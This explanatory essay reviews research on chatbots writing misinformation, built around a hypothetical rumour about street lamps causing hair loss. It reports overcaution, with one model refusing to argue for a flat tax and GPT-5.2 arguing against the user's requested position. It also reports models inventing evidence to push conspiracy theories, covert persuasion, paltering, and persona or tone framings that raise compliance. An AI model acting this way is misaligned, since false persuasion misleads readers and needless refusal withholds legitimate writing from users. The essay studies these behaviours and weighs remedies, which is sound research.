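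In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether describing a reader in the request changes what chatbots write. They used eight models, 324 false narratives and four languages, and combined six countries, five generations and five political positions into 150 imaginary readers. They collected about 1.6 million texts. The share that presented the narrative without any warning rose from 78.2% to 82.2% when the request described a reader.

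That four-point average combines very different results. The increase was ten points for Gemma 2, four for GPT-4o and only one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Llama 3 showed a one-point decrease. In English the increase was eight points, and in Hindi it was close to zero. The requests that described a reader also told the model to be specific and use cultural details, so the description of the reader may not account for the whole effect. All of those requests included the same additions, so the number of texts doesn't remove this problem.

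Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. A newer study, *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026), covers 16 models and ten languages, but it is mainly about how well models tailor texts and whether software can still detect that the texts are machine-written.

For the Pellworth notice, these results suggest that naming an audience would change compliance by a few points, at least in models that sometimes refuse. They don't show what happens when users describe themselves. A profile of a worried pensioner could describe either the user or the intended reader, and a chatbot has more reason to reassure a worried user than to refuse a text aimed at such a reader.

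### The chatbot's role and the user's manners

The main experiment on tone, *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025), tested four old OpenAI models and is now of historical interest. The researchers asked the models to play an invented character who liked spreading disinformation and to write social media posts on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They made the request politely, neutrally or impolitely, and two of them checked all 19,800 posts for false or misleading content.

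With the two later models, they also varied a short hidden instruction that described the chatbot as either "an AI assistant" or "a helpful assistant". This slightly changes the chatbot's own role, which is separate from the character in the posts. The table shows how often the models produced a false post, with or without a disclaimer.

| Model and role | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|
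| GPT-3.5, AI assistant | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5, helpful assistant | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4, AI assistant | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, helpful assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With GPT-3.5 in the role of a plain assistant, compliance with polite and impolite requests differed by 66 points. When the role included the word "helpful", the difference was two points. The effect of tone therefore depended almost entirely on the role. GPT-4 complied so often that neither tone nor role could make much difference.

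The 66-point difference is weaker evidence about tone than it appears, because the experiment used only one basic wording for each tone, and the impolite one also mentioned being short of time. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write the polite and impolite versions, asking for one that a chatbot would probably fulfil and one that it probably wouldn't, so they chose the wordings partly for their expected effect. Politeness is also a poor substitute for worry, since a frightened resident may well be curt. The deceitful character appeared in every request, so the results can't show how much that character contributed.

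FitzGerald and colleagues put the same questions to Grok-2 Mini in its ordinary form and in "Fun Mode", which xAI designed to be edgy and playful. In Fun Mode, Grok more consistently presented conspiracy theories as one side of an open debate, and it often made light of them. It also sent users to sites that promoted them. The users and topics were also the same in both modes, so the assigned character is the most likely cause of the difference, though xAI may have changed other settings too.

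The developer supplied that character. A user who asks the chatbot to play a Pellworth barber has explicitly asked for pretence and knows the barber may be wrong, whereas someone who switches on a playful mode and asks a factual question may still expect a factual answer. The comparison shows that a role can affect accuracy even when nobody has asked for fiction, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary role-play.

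### Whether newer models are less affected

Some evidence suggests that personas matter less in newer models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) counted how often 16 open models refused harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. Most requests asked how a particular kind of person would do the task, using 15 descriptions based on gender, race, religion or disability.

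Qwen gives the clearest example of improvement. On the offensiveness task, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 17.3% of the requests that mentioned a kind of person (a persona) and none of those that didn't, while the later Qwen 2.5 32B refused no requests of either type. Google's models changed in the opposite direction. Gemma 7B refused 0.2% of the requests with a persona, while the later Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of them and almost none of the requests without one. Across the whole study, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

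Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated the effects of personas, which is a good reason not to attribute every difference between responses to the stated identity. However, persona effects declined in the Llama models partly because refusals became rare. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness requests that mentioned a kind of person, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%, so no description could reduce its refusals much further. Similarly, GPT-4 already produced false posts at a rate of 99%, which left almost no room for politeness to increase it.

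The study also concerns mistaken refusals of harmless tasks. A model might treat all users equally on those tasks and still leave out a correction when a worried resident asks for a notice. The requests also asked for another person's point of view, which is closer to giving the chatbot a role than to telling it who the user is. The study and the Claude results on trivia make it reasonable to expect smaller effects in current models, but Grok's behaviour in late 2025 is a reason not to assume that the effects have disappeared.

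### Changing one element at a time

A clean experiment would start with a plain request for a notice about the lamps and hair loss, leaving open what the notice should claim. Researchers would then add or omit four elements independently:

- a role, such as having the chatbot write as a barber
- an identity, such as the user mentioning that he lives in Pellworth
- a worried tone
- a stated belief that the rumour is true.

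This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of the request. An irrelevant sentence of the same length should replace any missing element, so that length can't explain the result. Each element also needs several wordings, or the experiment could repeat the main weakness of the work on politeness. The intended reader and the chatbot's hidden instructions should be the same in all versions.

Comparing all the requests that include an element with all those that omit it gives its average effect. For tone, this is

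effect of tone = compliance rate with worry − compliance rate without worry

Researchers should also check whether the effect depends on another element, as it did for GPT-3.5:

interaction = effect of tone with a role − effect of tone without a role

Suppose researchers used 200 false claims, producing 3,200 responses per model. If about half the responses complied and each were independent, the average effect of an element would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The margin for the interaction would be about 7 points, because it compares four smaller groups. The average difference of four points that Leite and colleagues found would be barely detectable, and a four-point difference between two effects would be too small to detect.

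The claims should be ones the model rejects when asked neutrally, and they should range from harmless to dangerous so that some requests could plausibly either succeed or fail.

Worry and belief are hard to separate because most people who worry about the lamps believe the rumour. But a resident who disbelieves the rumour could be just as worried about it, perhaps because his elderly neighbour has stopped going out after dark. He would have the same identity, tone and wish to protect people as a resident who believes it. If his notice called the rumour false while the other resident's notice repeated it, the difference would come from their beliefs rather than from being a concerned citizen.

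## Whether false text can be prevented without refusing legitimate writing

A false column about the Pellworth lamps does harm mainly by changing what readers believe or do. The size of that effect partly determines how much legitimate writing is worth giving up to prevent such columns.

### What a misleading chatbot does to beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes, and the participants rated it again. In all but the third experiment, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

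| Experiment and model | Change in belief when the chatbot argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

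About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check, yet arguing for them generally worked about as well as arguing against them. Very large changes, however, were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in that case, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. In the first two experiments, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the accurate one's. The last experiment included a fourth model, GPT-5.2, which mostly wouldn't promote the theories. When it was told to raise belief in them, belief fell by 14.0 points.

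Correction worked well in both experiments. After the first, participants whom the chatbot had misled read a notice saying so, then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. But this correction was unusually thorough and came within minutes, and a Pellworth pensioner who reads a false notice on a lamp post would get nothing like it.

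People were also less willing to spread the false theories than to believe them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for it, that proportion rose by only four to nine points, and each of these increases could have been due to chance.

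These experiments probably overstate how much a newspaper column would persuade readers, because the participants were undecided and a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts, which a column can't. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes an analysis of seven earlier studies in which the results depended heavily on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

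### Why persuasive text may have little influence

Other experiments show that chatbots persuade well. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, mostly on British policy questions. Tadepalli reports that the models moved opinions about five points further than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that models from four companies persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. In earlier studies described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

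People in such experiments have agreed to a conversation in which the chatbot argues with them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since people don't have to argue with a chatbot. However, they studied opinions about one policy, not false claims in texts that users request and pass on.

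Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue more broadly that producing more false text doesn't necessarily lead people to read or believe more of it. They describe attention as the "main bottleneck", because people have limited time and false text already competes with entertainment, advertising and real news. People who read a lot of misinformation mostly go looking for it, and they could find plenty before chatbots existed. False text was also already easy to produce without chatbots.

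Newer evidence has weakened one part of this case. Simon and Altay thought models might persuade better when arguing for claims the evidence supported, but Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage of that kind in average belief. The point about attention doesn't depend on that advantage. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that models have become very good at persuasion but still expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve. Tadepalli likewise finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies.

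Simon and Altay were writing about national elections, and they acknowledge that AI-generated text could have more effect where little other information circulates. Pellworth is such a place, and if nobody else has written about the lamps, one column in the local paper may be all that most residents ever read about them. The resident who asked for the column also reads it, and he is already paying attention. The supply argument is therefore a good reason not to refuse large amounts of legitimate writing, but it does little to justify leaving out a one-sentence correction.

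Warnings offer some protection without restricting what a chatbot writes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people were less persuaded by a chatbot if they read a general warning first. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade also reduced its effect. Such warnings work inside the chatbot's app, but a user can copy the text elsewhere without the warning.

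### Refusal and over-refusal

When a chatbot refuses to write an opinion column that would include a false rumour, it also withholds the column's legitimate arguments. There are few current counts of how often chatbots refuse legitimate opinion writing. One comes from the preparations for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which researchers asked GPT-5.6-terra to argue for 60 British policy positions and checked five opening replies for each, or ten if a position seemed to cause problems. In 5 of 10 attempts, the model refused to argue for a flat tax that might raise taxes on poorer people and offered a comparison of tax systems instead.

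If the model refused nothing else, it refused in 5 of 305 replies, or less than 2%. The rate is low, but a flat tax is a matter of opinion and the request contained no false claim. The model also wrote the argument half the time, so it doesn't seem to have been following a fixed rule. The researchers mostly chose positions on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the rate can't be generalized to all opinion writing. But the refusals show that over-refusal of ordinary political argument still happens, although rates were much higher in 2023.

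In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually resisted instructions to promote a theory, more often by arguing against it (62.5% of conversations) than by refusing outright (15.6%). It complied in 21.4%. Only 3.6% of the claims it made under these instructions were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Those three models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations. Developers have since released newer models, but the results show that a capable model can resist such instructions and that most leading models of early 2026 did not.

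Arguing the other side suits that experiment better than it suits Pellworth. In the experiment, the researchers gave the instructions, and the person talking to the model benefited when it ignored them. The resident who wants a column is giving the instructions himself. If he asks for 400 words against the lamps and gets 400 words defending them, he loses the column he wanted along with the false claim.

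The experiments also provide little evidence of whether models overcorrect. Only 2% of the participants' theories were true, so a model could do well by opposing nearly everything that sounded like a conspiracy. A Pellworth resident who suspects that the lamp contract went to the mayor's cousin might be right, and a chatbot that argued him out of it would then do harm.

### Keeping the argument and removing the falsehood

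In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues tested a milder remedy: they instructed GPT-4o to persuade with accurate arguments only. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect of those arguments on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its arguments against the theories worked about as well as before.

There were two reasons for the drop. In 14.8% of the conversations the model did not argue for the theory, often because it talked itself out of the task as it brought up accurate facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. If x is the average change in the remaining 85.2%, then

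0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.6

so x is about 7.9 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for about four points of the drop, and conversations in which the model abandoned its side for about three.

The remaining 7.9 points are a problem for this remedy. A model can mislead by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out their context, which researchers call paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the second experiment, belief in the theories rose by 11.5 points. So the true report about three residents losing their hair could still appear in the Pellworth column. The instruction also works only where the model knows the facts, so it does not help with the bats. The researchers did not preregister the experiment, which used an old model.

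Removing false claims would change little for most opinion writers. A resident who dislikes the new lamps could still complain about their price and the lost charm of the old ones, and would lose only the claim about hair. Comedy writers would lose more, because their characters, such as a barber, may need to say false things. A workable rule therefore needs an exception for fiction, but a dishonest user could then exploit it by calling his column a short story.

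A chatbot can instead write what the user wants and add a note that the hair-loss claim is false. This preserves the comedy, the debate speech and the parody. The strong effect of correction in the conspiracy experiments is encouraging, but it came from a whole conversation. A note is a line or two below a draft that the user may be in a hurry to send. Researchers could measure how much a note helps by giving some people drafts with one and others drafts without, then counting how many in each group still publish the claim. A correction inside the column would also reach the neighbours, but the user can delete it.

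A chatbot can ask what the text is for, but it then has only more words to judge, and such judgements can be unreliable. Yuan and colleagues show that OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, but refused the same question when the wording was slightly blunter. A user who wants to deceive his neighbours can say that the column is for a play, and honest users may resent the extra question. Asking about evidence, such as who counted the bats, would be more useful, because the answer would show whether the column can state the claim as fact.

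### Training on the finished answer

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a training method called "safe-completions", which rewards the finished answer instead of the decision to refuse. To test it, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in this respect, and human reviewers compared the models' answers to requests about illegal or harmful activities. The reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They also found the safe-completions model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its share of answers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower.

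The results were similar when reviewers compared GPT-5 with o3, though those models differ in many other ways. So safety and helpfulness can improve together, at least for the requests tested. An automated evaluation also covered erotic content, hate speech and private information, but none of the tests covered misinformation.

Whether the method would help in Pellworth depends on the grader. The reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score, and these invented scores show how it might work:

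| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column that blames the lamps for hair loss | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Column on the lamps' other faults, with a note on what it omits | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Here the model learns to write the honest column. But if the grader's rules don't cover everyday falsehoods, the false column gets a safety score of 1.0 and the highest reward of the three, so training would teach the model to include the rumour.

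Those rules also matter in deliberative alignment, a related method that OpenAI used for o1 and o3 and built into safe-completions. The developer adds the relevant safety policy to a request and tells a model to consult it before answering. A second model discards unsafe results. The developer then removes the policy from the requests and trains the model on them with the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules. The pyrotechnics example shows the limit of this method, because o3 reasoned about its rules but still reached opposite answers to the same question. Those rules focused on what the user seemed to want.

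OpenAI has since rewritten its policy on wrongdoing to focus on whether an answer would meaningfully help someone do harm. A similar rule for opinion writing could be based on whether the text presents as fact something the model would call false if asked. This rule would allow one-sided argument, but it would need exceptions for fiction, satire and debate practice, and the model would spend time reasoning about them before answering even a simple request.

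OpenAI had adopted these methods for GPT-5, but they may not explain why GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model that came after the same change, was the worst of eight at keeping its corrections in routine work requests. The tests also differed in that the instructions in the conspiracy experiments openly called for invented evidence, while the work requests looked innocent. OpenAI's training may have taught its models to resist obvious deception without teaching them to correct a false detail in somebody's homework.

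### Steering a model towards correction

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can try to bring back the missing corrections directly. The team behind *Knowing but Not Correcting* did this with the 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected alone but accepted inside a task. Chen and colleagues took 30 other pairs of requests and averaged the difference in the model's activity between correcting a claim and accepting it. They then added this difference, the correction direction, to the model's activity in one of its middle layers as it wrote:

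new activity = old activity + α × correction direction

The number α sets the strength of the push. A second method, amplification, needs no example pairs. It finds the words that draw much more attention in the later layers than in the earlier ones and strengthens their influence on the answer. These words are usually the false claim. The researchers compared both methods with a plain instruction to check the user's facts. They also gave each version of the model part of a difficult multiple-choice exam to see whether it had lost any general ability.

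| Method | Qwen3.5-9B: claims corrected | Qwen3.5-9B: exam score | Llama 3.1 8B: claims corrected | Llama 3.1 8B: exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 77.6% | 39.6% | 21.4% |
| Instruction to check facts | 20.5% | 78.9% | 38.1% | 20.6% |
| Correction direction | 58.2% | 61.0% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Amplification | 32.8% | 86.7% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

The gains on Qwen are real but somewhat overstated. The researchers had selected claims that Qwen accepted, so its correction rate started at zero, and almost any disturbance might restore a few corrections. A push in a random direction restored 2 of 20. For Qwen, they also counted answers that cast doubt on a claim without rejecting it. Amplification worked much better on wrong details about real things (43.0%) than on wholly invented events (14.5%), where the model has less conflicting information to draw on.

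It is harder to judge how much the method harms a model's other abilities. Qwen's exam score fell by nearly 17 points with the correction direction, which would be a large loss in exchange for fewer false columns. But Llama's score rose by almost 13 points with the same method, and there is no obvious reason why correcting false claims should improve exam scores. The exam had only 233 questions, and the researchers left out answers that hit the length limit, so the scores may partly reflect which answers the model finished.

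A more serious gap is that every claim in the test was false, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Before using this method, a developer would need to know how often the steered model "corrects" true statements, such as the real price of the lamps. Steering can also improve refusals without reducing their number. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves a model's decision to refuse in place but pushes its answer towards explanations and constructive alternatives. The Pellworth resident would get an explanation for the refusal, but not his column.

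### The same column under each remedy

Suppose a resident who believes the rumour asks for a column demanding that the council remove the lamps because they make people bald.

| Remedy | What he gets | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No column | The resident, and anyone with a legitimate use for a similar text |
| True facts only | A column about the price and look of the lamps | Comedy writers, unless fiction is exempt, and readers whom true facts mislead |
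| A note beside the text | The column he wanted, with a note that the hair-loss claim is false | His neighbours, if he ignores the note |
| A correction inside the text | A column against the lamps that calls the rumour unfounded | A debate student assigned to defend the rumour |
| Asking about purpose | A question, then probably the false column | Honest users, who lose time, and the neighbours of dishonest ones |
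| Training on the finished answer | The honest column if the grader penalises the rumour, otherwise the false one | People with true claims that the grader thinks are false |
| Reasoning over written rules | Whatever the rules prescribe, after a delay | Users whose situation the rules don't foresee |
| Steering towards correction | A better chance of a correction | Users with true claims, and perhaps everyone who needs the model for other work |

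For this resident, the honest column with a note about what it leaves out seems best. He can still make his case against the council, and he learns that the lamps aren't to blame for his hair. The same response works for the resident who invented the story, since it gives him nothing false to print. It doesn't work for the writer of the barber comedy, who needs the false lines and knows they are false. A chatbot therefore has to distinguish fiction from text that readers will take as fact. That is easier than guessing whether a stranger is honest, though the chatbot will sometimes get it wrong.

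### What would change each side's mind

Training on the finished answer makes most sense if safety training reacts to wording, because a false paragraph is the same however the user asked for it. Repeating the controlled comparison by Yuan and colleagues with everyday falsehoods could test this explanation directly. If the grader penalised false claims in opinion columns and the resulting model still included them whenever a request looked routine, the wording of requests during refusal training would be a poor explanation.

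If the chatbot is simply doing its task, the obvious remedy is to make accuracy part of the task. The conspiracy experiments support this, since one instruction removed most of GPT-4o's false claims. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, a similar instruction restored only a fifth of Qwen's corrections and none of Llama's. This may be because those requests also discouraged extra comments, which conflicted with the instruction to check facts. Researchers could test this by removing the discouragement and keeping the instruction. If the corrections still didn't return, following the task would not be the main cause.

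Defenders of one-sided writing want chatbots to put a note beside the text and refuse only when the harm would be serious. That position depends on the user acting as a responsible author. It would be much weaker if most people who received a note published the false claim anyway, or if neighbours believed a chatbot's column far more readily than one the resident had written himself. Their opponents, who would accept more refusals, should reconsider if those refusals mostly blocked harmless opinions like the one about the flat tax.

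Sceptics would rather improve sources, warnings and fact-checks than restrict writing requests. Two kinds of evidence should change their minds. One is a large sample of real writing requests in which chatbots often asserted claims that they reject when asked. The other is a field study in which such texts reached people who hadn't looked for them and changed what they believed. In Pellworth, researchers would for such a study ask residents about the lamps before and after the column appeared.
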